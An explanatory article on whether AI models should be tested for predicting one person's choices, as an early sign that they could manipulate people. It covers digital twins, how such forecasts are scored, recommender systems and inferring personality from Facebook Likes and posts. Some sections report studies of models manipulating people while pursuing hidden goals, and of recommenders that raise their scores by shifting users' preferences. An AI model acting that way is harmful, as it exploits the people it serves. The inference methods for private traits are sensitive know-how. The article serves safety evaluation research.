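# Testing AI models for the ability to predict a particular person's choices

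## What it means to predict one person's choices, and why it might need testing

Individual-level prediction means forecasting what one person will choose, using data about that person. Online shops and streaming services have done this for years to decide what to recommend. More recently, researchers have given a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) a long record of one person's answers and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. They call a model set up this way a digital twin. AI developers already test new models for abilities that could enable serious harm. It is an open question whether they should also test how well a model predicts individuals, as an early sign that it could manipulate them.

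### Traits, choices and responses to a message

Ines, an invented subscriber, is 41 and pays £12 a month for an online newspaper. Her subscription runs out on Friday. The publisher has three years of her reading history, the dates of two earlier renewals and an email she sent complaining about the last price rise. The publisher could try to work out three different things from this material.

One is a trait, a lasting disposition that psychologists measure by questionnaire. The email suggests that Ines is careful with money, but to check, the publisher would have to ask her to fill in a scale. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions, including a scale that places people between "tightwad" and "spendthrift".

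Another kind of prediction is about a choice, such as whether Ines will renew on Friday at £12. Nobody needs a questionnaire to check it, because what she does on Friday will show whether it was right.

The publisher might also want to know how a message would change Ines's choice, such as an email warning that her current price ends at midnight. That takes two forecasts, one with the email and one without, and the difference between them is the uplift. The publisher can check only one of these forecasts on Friday, because Ines will either have received the email or not.

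Skill at one of these tasks does not guarantee skill at another. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a language model either basic demographic facts about each of 1,052 Americans or a two-hour interview plus survey answers. The correlation between predicted and measured personality traits was 0.73 with demographics and 0.86 with the interview and survey answers. The same people had played five economic games for real money, deciding for example how much to share with a stranger. The interview and survey answers did not improve predictions of those choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone.

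Predicting what someone will choose also differs from predicting how they will respond to a message. If Ines is 97% likely to renew whatever the publisher sends her, it can predict her choice almost perfectly but gains nothing by writing to her. The reader it can persuade may be one who is about 50% likely to renew, for whom its forecast looks poor.

### The choice task in symbols

The middle task, predicting a choice, can be written as:

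P(choice | person record, situation)

This reads as "the probability of a choice, given the person record and the situation".

The choice has to come from a list of options fixed in advance, here "renews by Friday" and "does not renew by Friday". A vaguer target, such as "stays loyal", lets the forecaster decide afterwards what counts as a correct prediction.

The person record is the data about one person that the model receives. It can be long. The interviews that Park and colleagues collected averaged 6,491 words, and the answers in *Twin-2K-500* run to about 128,000 characters per person. The record must not contain the answer, or the model could look it up instead of predicting it. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions from their test because those questions closely resembled ones in the interview.

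The situation is everything about the moment of choosing that could matter, including the price, the deadline, any message the person receives, and how easy the cancel button is to find. Without it, the formula describes a general tendency, which is close to a trait. If the price is £15 instead of £12, Ines faces a new situation and the publisher needs a new forecast.

Finally, P is a probability, so if the model gives Ines a 70% chance of renewing and she cancels, that alone does not show that the model was wrong. Over many people given a 70% chance, about 70% should renew. Most studies of digital twins use a simpler measure, accuracy. They ask the model for one answer per question and count how often it matches the person's own.

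### A forecast for Ines, or an average that happens to fit her

Suppose that 73 of every 100 subscribers renew. A publisher can predict that every subscriber will renew and be right 73% of the time without looking at anyone's record. If one subscriber, Ines, renews, the prediction about her will be correct, even though it was based only on how subscribers behave as a group.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment that separates predicting a group's answers from predicting each person's. A model's answers for a group of people are shuffled at random among those people, which preserves the average and spread of the answers but removes any information about individuals. If the model's results look equally good after the shuffle, it was not predicting individuals' answers. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 behavioural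 studies with digital twins, they found that the twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about who differed from the average.

A model's average prediction can also be wrong while its predictions still contain information about individuals. For example, it might put everyone's chance of renewing 20 points too high but still rank them correctly, with Ines above the neighbour who is about to cancel.

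The ranking matters more to anyone worried about manipulation. A publisher can use a group average to pick the one email that works best overall, but it needs a forecast for each person to have a reason to send Ines a different email from the one it sends her neighbour.

### How to score the forecast

Suppose the publisher asks 1,000 subscribers whether they would renew at £12, yes or no, and has a model guess each person's answer.

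| Quantity | How the publisher gets it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (chance) | Toss a coin for each person | 50% |
| Baseline (commonest answer) | Write "yes" for everyone | 73% |
| Accuracy without the person record | Ask the model, telling it nothing about the person | 72% |
| Accuracy with the person record | Ask the same model, with each person's data | 75% |
| Repeat consistency | Ask the same people again two weeks later | 93% |

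A baseline is the accuracy that someone can reach without the person record. Besides the two in the table, researchers often use a forecast from demographics alone. The gain from personal data is the model's accuracy with the record minus the same model's accuracy without it. Here that is 75 − 72 = 3 points. Readers need the baseline as well as the gain, because a model can gain a lot from the records and still barely beat the baseline. If the model had scored only 60% without the records, the gain would have been 15 points, but the model would still have beaten the rule "write yes for everyone" by only two points.

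Repeat consistency is how often people give the same answer when someone asks them again. It serves as a practical ceiling, because it seems unreasonable to expect a model to match Ines better than she matches herself. Dividing accuracy by repeat consistency gives the relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = accuracy / repeat consistency = 75 / 93 ≈ 81%

That sounds like most of the way to perfect. But "yes for everyone" has a relative accuracy of 73 / 93, or 78%. The trouble is that the measure starts counting from zero, when the real starting point is the baseline. A corrected score fixes this:

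corrected score = (accuracy − baseline) / (repeat consistency − baseline)

The score is (75 − 73) / (93 − 73) = 0.10 when the baseline is the most common answer, so the model has closed a tenth of the gap between the baseline and the 93% consistency. If the question had offered four subscription plans and the most popular had attracted only 40% of people, the same 75% accuracy and 93% consistency would give a score of 0.66.

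The correction adapts a measure from economics. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) divide a theory's reduction in error over a naive rule by the largest possible reduction. Here, error is one minus accuracy, so their measure becomes the formula above, with repeat consistency used in place of the best achievable accuracy. They point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success for predicting stock movements but a very weak result for predicting the movement of the Earth.

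The corrected score is unstable when the baseline is close to the ceiling, because the denominator is then so small that a slight change in accuracy changes the result a lot. The score also depends on which questions the tester picks. And repeat consistency is not a strict limit on a model's accuracy. If a person says yes 80% of the time, independently each time, she gives the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time.

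Real studies have produced figures like the invented 75% and 73%. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, giving partial credit for near misses. Twins given the full record of more than 500 answers per person scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person, while random answers scored 0.629. The full record therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. It did improve the ranking of people, raising the average correlation between twins and humans from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197, which Peng and colleagues still call modest.

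Park and colleagues report a slightly lower raw accuracy, but it is much stronger evidence that a model can predict individual people's choices. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, their model matched 72.8% of people's answers exactly. Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3%, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the corrected score is 0.67. Relative accuracy is 92%, but quoting it alone could mislead because always choosing the most common answer would score 75% on that measure.

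### Manipulation, dangerous capabilities and precursors

From here on, "manipulation" means influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, rather than giving them reasons. An email telling Ines what she read last year and what a rival paper costs gives her reasons. It would be manipulation to send her a fake countdown at the hour when, according to her record, she buys things she later regrets.

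Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) covers accounts based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. For instance, if manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips do not count. Joel Rudinow's 1978 account bears most directly on prediction. In it, a manipulator uses deception or plays on a supposed weakness of the target. A manipulator has to identify a weakness before playing on it, and a good model of the person might do that for them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges that real conversations mix manipulation with rational persuasion, so any test will have to deal with borderline cases.

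A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) separate this from whether a model is inclined to cause harm. The distinction matters especially for manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it changed people's minds.

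*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a skill dangerous only if it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. For individual prediction, the obvious constraint is labour, since a swindler who can study one victim closely cannot do the same for a million. Test results also depend on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from cybersecurity in which one model's success rate rose from 5% to 71% when testers gave it better tools. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers made too little effort.

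A precursor is an ability that testers measure because they expect it to appear before a more harmful one and contribute to it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring that the harmful ability be impossible without the precursor. Predicting one person's choices probably fails that standard, since a model can persuade people it knows nothing about. It could still meet the looser one. Shevlane and colleagues count accurately predicting how a lie will affect a human among the skills that make up deception, though this involves predicting how someone will respond to a message, which is more than predicting what they will choose.

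Even a real precursor may give no useful warning. Barnett and Thiergart note that the harmful ability might follow too quickly for the next round of tests to catch it, appear at the same time as the precursor, or appear without it.

### Is it worth measuring first?

This ability may be worth measuring before models can manipulate well, though in one respect it is already late to do so. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which models out-persuaded political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade. It is still unclear how much a model gains from knowing the particular person it is talking to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some studies of personalised messages find an advantage of about three percentage points, while others find a small effect or none.

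A prediction test doesn't have to influence anyone, because a tester can score a model against answers that people have already given. To measure manipulation directly, Akbulut and colleagues needed 10,101 participants, many of whom talked with a model pursuing a hidden goal, and research ethics ruled out exposing them to real harm. But being easier to run doesn't justify a prediction test if getting better at predicting what Ines will do doesn't make a model better at changing it. The test would then flag a harmless recommendation engine that predicts well and miss a model that predicts poorly but can persuade almost anyone.

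## How recommender systems predict the next choice

A recommender system ranks films, articles or products for each person by predicting what that person will watch, click or buy. Companies have far more data for these predictions than any study of digital twins has had.

Recommender systems start from a log in which each line records a person, an item, a time and what the person did, such as giving four stars or watching for 40 seconds before swiping away. A star rating is explicit feedback, but most lines hold implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that the system has to use to infer whether the person liked the item.

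### Matrix factorisation by hand

The log can be viewed as a table with a row for each person, a column for each item, and a cell for each person's rating of each item. Most cells are empty because nobody rates more than a small part of a large catalogue, and the recommender system predicts the ratings that would fill them.

Matrix factorisation does this by giving every person and every item a short list of numbers, called a vector. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe lists of 20 to 100 numbers. Each position in the list stands for a quality, perhaps how serious a film is. The film's number says how much of the quality it has, and the person's number says how much she likes it. Nobody picks these qualities. The system finds whatever numbers fit the known ratings best, and some of them have no obvious meaning. The forecast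 is then:

predicted rating = user vector · item vector

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. In practice, the system also adds the average of all ratings, an offset for the item (some items are popular with everyone) and an offset for the person (some people rate harshly).

Suppose that Ines's newspaper asks readers to rate articles from one to five stars, and that her vector is (0.8, −0.5). A guide to cutting energy bills has the vector (1.0, 0.2), and an interview with a film director has (−0.6, 0.8).

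| | Energy guide | Director interview |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Ines's offset | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Article's offset | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| User vector · item vector | (0.8 × 1.0) + (−0.5 × 0.2) = +0.70 | (0.8 × −0.6) + (−0.5 × 0.8) = −0.88 |
| Predicted rating | 4.20 | 3.02 |

Without the dot product, the interview would rank above the guide, 3.9 to 3.5, for every reader. Ines's offset lowers both forecasts equally, so it doesn't change their order. Only the dot product lets the model rank the guide first for her and the interview first for her neighbour.

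The system learns the vectors by correcting its mistakes. It goes through the known ratings one at a time, compares each with its forecast and adjusts the numbers:

new user vector = old user vector + γ × (error × item vector − λ × old user vector)

Here γ sets the size of each step, and λ keeps the numbers small so that the model does not just memorise the ratings. If Ines gives the guide five stars, the error is 5 − 4.2 = 0.8. With γ and λ both at 0.1, her vector becomes (0.872, −0.479). The system corrects the guide's vector in the same way, but the change to her vector alone raises the forecast for the guide to 4.28 and lowers the forecast for the interview, which she has never rated, to 2.99.

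### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings with 10% less error than its own system, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films, which filled roughly 1% of the cells in the table. (Researchers later re-identified some of the customers.)

Netflix scored contest entries by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared mistake. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) reports that predicting each film's average rating for everybody produced an error of 1.054 stars on the data behind the public leaderboard, while Netflix's existing system, Cinematch, produced 0.951. The winning team, which included Koren, Bell and Volinsky, reached 0.855 on the same data in 2009.

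After nearly three years and 44,014 submissions, the winning forecasts in the Netflix Prize had an error 19% below the film-average baseline, an improvement of a fifth of a star. Koren and colleagues write that their winning entries combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from variants of matrix factorisation.

The contest also didn't require teams to predict which of the 17,770 films a customer would pick. Every film in the test was one the customer had rated, so the teams only had to predict how much customers liked films they had already picked.

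### A history as a string

Basic matrix factorisation ignores order, so it would represent Ines the same way if she had read her articles in reverse. A sequence model treats her history as an ordered sequence and predicts what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. The history might show that she read an energy guide and then a Budget report to the end, then closed a director interview after five seconds.

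In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta (2024) represented a person's history as a string of alternating items and actions, so that one model could make two kinds of prediction. When the string ends with an action, the model predicts the next item, and the system uses these predictions to draw a shortlist from an enormous catalogue. When the string ends with an item, the model predicts what the person will do with it, and the system uses these predictions to rank the shortlist. The second kind of prediction is close to the formula P(choice | person record, situation), where the situation includes the item on offer.

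A language model works with a vocabulary of around 100,000 word pieces, but a large platform has billions of items and gains more every minute. To handle this, Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, gives each video a three-part code that runs from coarse to fine. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model generates a code and the system looks up the matching video. Similar videos share parts of their codes, which helps the model handle new uploads. The record for each person includes their age, gender, last 20 videos, 256 videos they responded to well and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos.

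YouTube has built a recommender that is closer still to an ordinary language model. *PLUM* (2025) describes how YouTube took a model already trained on text and trained it further on records of what users watched. The system is now live on the site.

### How well the new systems do

For an offline test, engineers hide the latest part of the log and check whether the model can predict it. In Zhai and colleagues' test, the older system included the right item in its top 100 suggestions 29.0% of the time, and the new one 36.9%. Both systems used personal data, so the difference measures progress in modelling, not the benefit of using personal data. *TGR* (2026) reports a much larger gain at Tencent for new users, about whom a platform knows little. The system's top suggestion was right 4.5% of the time before, and 26.1% after it added interests that a language model had inferred in advance.

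In *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026) enlarged a Netflix model from 2 million to 1 billion parameters and estimated where its performance would level off. Their score averages one divided by the rank of the right title, so it is 1 if the right title always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The estimated ceiling was 0.31 for long-term personal taste, 0.60 for short-term viewing, and about 1 for the behaviour that depends least on the individual and mostly on timing, what is available and what everyone is watching.

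In a live test, a company gives the new system to a random share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Kuaishou has published several such tests, including those of *UniFormer* (2026), of *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) in its Brazilian app, and of *OneLoc* (2025), which recommends local services.

| System | Where | Change in the live test |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Meta | +12.4% on the main engagement measure, +4.4% on the main consumption measure |
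| *OneRec Technical Report* | Kuaishou, Kuaishou Lite | +0.54% and +1.24% time in the app |
| *UniFormer* | Kuaishou, Kuaishou Lite | +0.10% and +0.26% time in the app |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | Kwai Brazil | +0.37% usage time per device |
| *TGR* | One Tencent service | +1.03% time in the app |
| *OneLoc* | Kuaishou local services | +21.0% sales value |

The rows are not comparable, because each company measured a different thing against a different older system. They also do not measure accuracy. A live test shows how much people's behaviour changes when a new system chooses what they see, so it tests the system's influence on their choices as much as its ability to predict them.

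Kuaishou's results suggest that the two do not always go together. In the *OneRec Technical Report*, the generative model on its own only matched the old system. The gains in the table came after Kuaishou added a second model that scored the candidates and picked among them. In the first version, *OneRec* (2025), an extra stage of training called preference alignment raised the gain in watch time from 1.21% to 1.68%.

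### Why this accuracy transfers poorly to other choices

A newspaper's recommender could be excellent at picking the next article for Ines and still be no help in forecasting whether she will renew her subscription on Friday. One reason is that people mostly choose from what is on the screen, and the recommender selects what appears there as well as predicting what they will choose.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimate how much personalisation affects viewing on Netflix. They fitted a statistical model to the viewing of 2 million American users, then checked it against an experiment that randomly made some kinds of title more prominent, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. Recommending a title roughly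 triples the chance that an average user watches it. They estimate that viewing would fall by 12% if Netflix showed everyone the same list of popular titles, and by 4% if it used matrix factorisation of the kind it had used a decade earlier.

They also examine why people who get a Netflix recommendation for a title watch it so much more than average people who don't. About 51% of the gap exists because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch. Another 7% is the boost that a recommendation gives anyone. The remaining 42% is the extra boost it gives the people Netflix picks.

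The model behind that last figure assumes that a recommendation adds the same amount to a title's appeal for every user. If a recommendation triples the odds of watching, someone with a 0.1% chance of watching goes to 0.3%, and someone with a 10% chance goes to 25%. Picking people who already lean towards a title is therefore enough to produce a large extra boost, so the figure doesn't show that Netflix can tell who is easily swayed.

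Because the menu affects the choice, the log reflects the old system as well as the person. If the newspaper never shows Ines film news, her log will contain no clicks on it, and a new model trained on that log may predict that she dislikes film news. Changing the system also changes the next log. When Kuaishou sent all of one test group's requests to a later model, views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% in its main app and 36.7% in the Lite version, according to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025).

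Recommendations can also change what people believe about an item. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran a field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They randomised which films the site recommended to each person and asked people what they expected of films they had not seen. The recommendations changed those expectations, which helped to explain what people watched.

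Recommender systems predict small, frequent choices. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform where a typical user's feed shows about 400 videos a day, of which the user watches 120 for five seconds or more. Ines, by contrast, has renewed her newspaper subscription only twice in three years. Some of the platforms' accuracy also comes from knowing what a person did very recently. When Xu and colleagues used forecasts that were 48 hours old, the score for short-term viewing fell by 41%, while the score for long-term taste fell by at most 4%.

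These systems rely on many people having encountered the same items. Zhai and colleagues tested a version that used only information about each item's content, without the usual record of who had engaged with it. The right item was in its top 100 predictions 11.6% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the full system. Nobody has a log of millions of people facing the same job offer or family quarrel. Systems built on a language model may depend less on such logs, and for unusual choices they are the more relevant systems to test.

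### Raising the score by changing the user

A recommender's predictions change what people click, because they determine what goes at the top of the page. Perdomo and colleagues set out the theory of this effect, called performative prediction, in 2020. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises their idea of performative stability, a point at which the predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them.

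Suppose that Ines would click on a film story 20% of the time if the newspaper buried it, and that a higher forecast earns the story a better place on the page:

chance of a click = 0.2 + 0.5 × forecast

If the newspaper forecasts a 20% chance that a reader will click on a story, she clicks 30% of the time. If it then raises the forecast to 30%, she clicks 35% of the time. The process settles at 40%, where the forecast matches her click rate, but that rate is twice what it would have been if the newspaper had buried the story.

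In a more extreme case, the forecast completely determines how likely Ines is to click. Every forecast is then calibrated, because she clicks as often as the system predicts, but the expected error still varies. A forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible, while a forecast of 0% or 100% has none. A system optimized only to reduce its error would therefore do best by making Ines click every time or never.

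*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass a very demanding calibration test and still have the highest possible performative risk, which is the expected error once people have responded to the forecasts. A tester therefore cannot tell from good calibration on a live platform whether the system has learned about its users or shaped them.

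In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues study systems that could improve their results by changing the data they later receive, for instance by changing their users or driving some away. They call an incentive to do this "present" if the change would raise the system's score, and "revealed" if training would teach a capable enough system to exploit it. A training method that counts only the immediate response to each recommendation can keep the incentive hidden, because later changes in the user don't count toward the score.

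A weak system may also fail to act on a revealed incentive because the effect of its recommendations on users is too hard for it to learn. Better prediction of individual users could remove that obstacle. Krueger and colleagues tested their ideas in deliberately simple simulated environments, so they showed that the problem is possible but not how common it is on real platforms.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues propose a way to detect unwanted preference shifts before a recommender is launched. They train a model to predict how users' preferences would change under the recommender, compare those changes with shifts they define as safe, and penalise the recommender for departing from the safe shifts. In simulation, the penalised systems stayed much closer to the safe shifts. They hope the method will work on real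 data but acknowledge that there is no ground truth for human preferences to check it against. The method also needs a good model of how people's preferences change, which could also help someone change those preferences deliberately.

In *SimUSER* (2025), a recommender showed only action and horror films to 50 language-model agents simulating users. After about 20 pages, the agents tended to rate those genres higher and most others lower. Psychologists already know that people come to like what they see often, and a language model may have learned this pattern from text, so the result is not evidence of how much a real recommender changes a real person.

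### A field experiment with sleep reminders

Luo and colleagues have evidence from an experiment that the platform ran on real users in spring 2022 for a different purpose. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these videos slightly higher for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. It stopped doing so once a user had received one reminder. In the sample that Luo and colleagues analysed, 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

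Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to new data that the reminders produced for the system. It had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn whether they liked it, and it responded to the new data by recommending more celebrity videos.

On this account, the system discovered a taste that people already had, which is more plausible than one clip of under thirty seconds changing what they liked. It's harder to tell what the following weeks of extra celebrity videos did, because a taste that grew with exposure would produce much the same log as one that was there from the start. The effect is also large for such a small change, and it comes from one platform. Still, the experiment shows how a recommender can keep people up later without anyone intending it, by getting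 better at predicting what they will watch.

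## Inferring personality from digital traces

A recommender system predicts what people will do next directly from what they have done. Psychologists have tried adding an intermediate step, estimating people's traits from their online traces and then using those traits to predict behaviour. This approach is appealing because a trait should bear on many choices, including ones that nobody has recorded.

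Most of this research uses the Big Five traits: openness (interest in new ideas and art), conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry).

### From Facebook Likes to a trait score

The best-known study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), analysed the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. The data came from myPersonality, an app that let Facebook users take psychological tests and donate their profile data to research. A Like is a click that endorses a page, such as one for a band or a brand, and Likes were public by default at the time.

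The method starts from a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell holds 1 if the volunteer had that Like and 0 otherwise. Half the volunteers had 68 Likes or fewer, so the table is almost entirely zeros.

The next step shrinks the table. Singular value decomposition, a close relative of matrix factorisation, replaces each person's row with 100 numbers called components, each of which sums up a pattern of Likes that tend to occur together. A linear regression then finds the weights that best turn the components into a score on a personality questionnaire:

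predicted openness = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Suppose α is 3.8 on a five-point scale and only two components matter, arts pages with a weight of 0.3 and motor sport with a weight of −0.2. If Ines scores 0.5 on arts pages and −1.0 on motor sport, her predicted openness is 3.8 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 4.15.

About 54,000 of the volunteers had taken a 20-question personality test. Kosinski and colleagues fitted the weights on nine tenths of them, predicted the scores of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone.

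A Like can help the model predict a trait even if no one knows why the two are related. For example, liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied on weaker evidence from Likes of popular pages, such as Britney Spears.

Later studies inferred personality with similar accuracy. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues that pooled results from several kinds of social media data.

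| Trait | Correlation in Kosinski and colleagues | Correlation in Azucar and colleagues' meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 or lower | 0.35 |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 or lower | 0.33 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 or lower | 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.4 between predicted and measured scores is easy to overrate. If both follow a bell curve, the model puts a person on the correct side of the average 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

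Kosinski and colleagues point out that the correlation of 0.43 for openness is close to 0.50, the correlation between two sittings of the same questionnaire. The small gap is due as much to the questionnaire's limits as to the predictive power of the Likes, because the questionnaire had only about four questions per trait and people's scores on it were not very stable.

Other figures from the study look much better, including 88% for telling gay men from straight men and 85% for telling Democrats from Republicans. Each figure is the chance that the model can tell which is which when shown one random person from each group, not the share of people it classified correctly. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were labelled as gay, so guessing "straight" for every man would have been right 95.7% of the time.

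### What "more accurate than a spouse" measured

In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a model of this kind with volunteers' Facebook friends. Their sample was larger, with 86,220 volunteers who had each answered a 100-question personality test. The friends filled in a questionnaire about the volunteer they knew. The model's scores had an average correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' scores.

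According to the University of Cambridge, the model needed ten Likes to beat a work colleague at judging personality, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse. An average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the model to beat a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

"Accurate" here means agreeing with what people said about themselves. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, argue that self-report questionnaires measure self-concept, and that the answers reveal personality only indirectly. They cite correlations of 0.29 to 0.41 between people's ratings of themselves and observers' ratings of them. If Ines describes herself as disorganised and her husband disagrees, his view is scored as wrong, even though he has watched her file every receipt for ten years.

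The model also had the advantage over spouses of having learned from tens of thousands of completed questionnaires how Likes were related to self-ratings. The headline comparison did not test predictions of what the volunteer would do next. Ines's husband could be worse than the model at guessing her questionnaire score but much better at guessing whether she will renew her newspaper subscription.

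### Reading traits from text

People write far more than they click Like, so researchers have also looked for traits in text. An early method counts how often someone uses certain kinds of words, such as pronouns or words for emotions. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026), a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people found that these word categories explained about 5% of the variation in self-reported Big Five traits, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. Later systems learned from examples of text paired with the writer's personality test scores.

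A language model can skip that training because it has already learned from a huge amount of text in which people reveal what they are like. A researcher can give it someone's posts and ask about the writer. Researchers call this zero-shot prediction.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, used a version of this that closely follows how psychologists measure traits. They gave a model one person's Facebook posts and told it to answer a personality test as that person. The test has 60 questions, twelve for each trait, answered on a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". They converted the model's answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and compared those with the person's real scores.

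Di Cursi and colleagues took posts from the part of the myPersonality data that is still public and kept the 125 people with at least 25 posts. A typical person's posts came to roughly 870 words. They tested GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral).

When the models received posts and answered one question at a time, the average error for openness was 0.49 points for Gemma and 0.50 for GPT-4, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the distribution in a large reference population. But Gemma and Llama had a slightly lower error, 0.47, when they received no posts.

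A random draw is an easy baseline to beat. For scores that follow a bell curve, its average error is √2, or about 1.4, times the error from guessing the population mean for everyone. If the volunteers resembled the reference population, guessing the mean would have given an error of about 0.68 / 1.41 = 0.48. A model can therefore reach an error of 0.47 just by giving the answers that most people give.

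The posts helped in some cases. They cut GPT-4's error from 0.58 to 0.50 for openness and from 0.69 to 0.60 for agreeableness. The largest gain was Llama's on agreeableness when it answered all 60 questions at once, from 1.33 to 0.68, and it was so large because Llama's error without the posts was so high. Even with the posts, Llama did only a little better than a random draw, at 0.75, and by the same rough calculation worse than guessing the mean.

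The size of the errors also depended on people's scores. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50, but it was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. The median volunteer scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that tends to guess high will look very accurate for people with high scores and do badly on those with low ones. Across the traits, the models were generally weakest on people with unusual scores, for whom a personalised message would differ most from the standard one.

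More text did not reliably fix this. Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 increasing portions of the six longest sets of posts, and its error sometimes fell, sometimes rose and often hardly changed. In another test, they gave the models the person's true Big Five scores instead of posts. GPT-4's answers fit the scores for extraversion and neuroticism, but did so less consistently for the other traits. The small models still often tended towards average answers.

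The last result is compatible with *From Five Dimensions to Many*, in which models received 816 people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire and filled in nine other psychological scales as those people. The correlations between scales in the models' answers closely matched those in the human data, with an R² above 0.88. That figure measures how well the models reproduced the way traits go together across a group, not how well they predicted each person's answers.

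Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and three small models, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. They acknowledge that newer models may do better, particularly with long texts.

### From a trait to a choice

Suppose the newspaper infers how conscientious its subscribers are because it believes that conscientious people are more likely to renew. Its inferred scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the true trait, about the best in the table above. The true trait has a correlation of 0.3 with renewing. If the inferred score is linked to renewal only through the trait, the two correlations multiply:

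correlation of inferred trait with renewal = 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it explains, so a correlation of 0.12 means the inferred trait explains about 1.4% of the variation in who renews (0.12² = 0.0144).

Personality scores may not change the forecast for Ines at all. Suppose the newspaper uses its scores to split subscribers into a more and a less conscientious half, and being in the upper half has a correlation of 0.12 with renewing. If 73% of all subscribers renew, then about 78% of the upper half and 68% of the lower half renew. "Renews" is still the better guess for everyone, so accuracy stays at 73%. A publisher with a million subscribers might still make money from the ten-point difference between the two groups.

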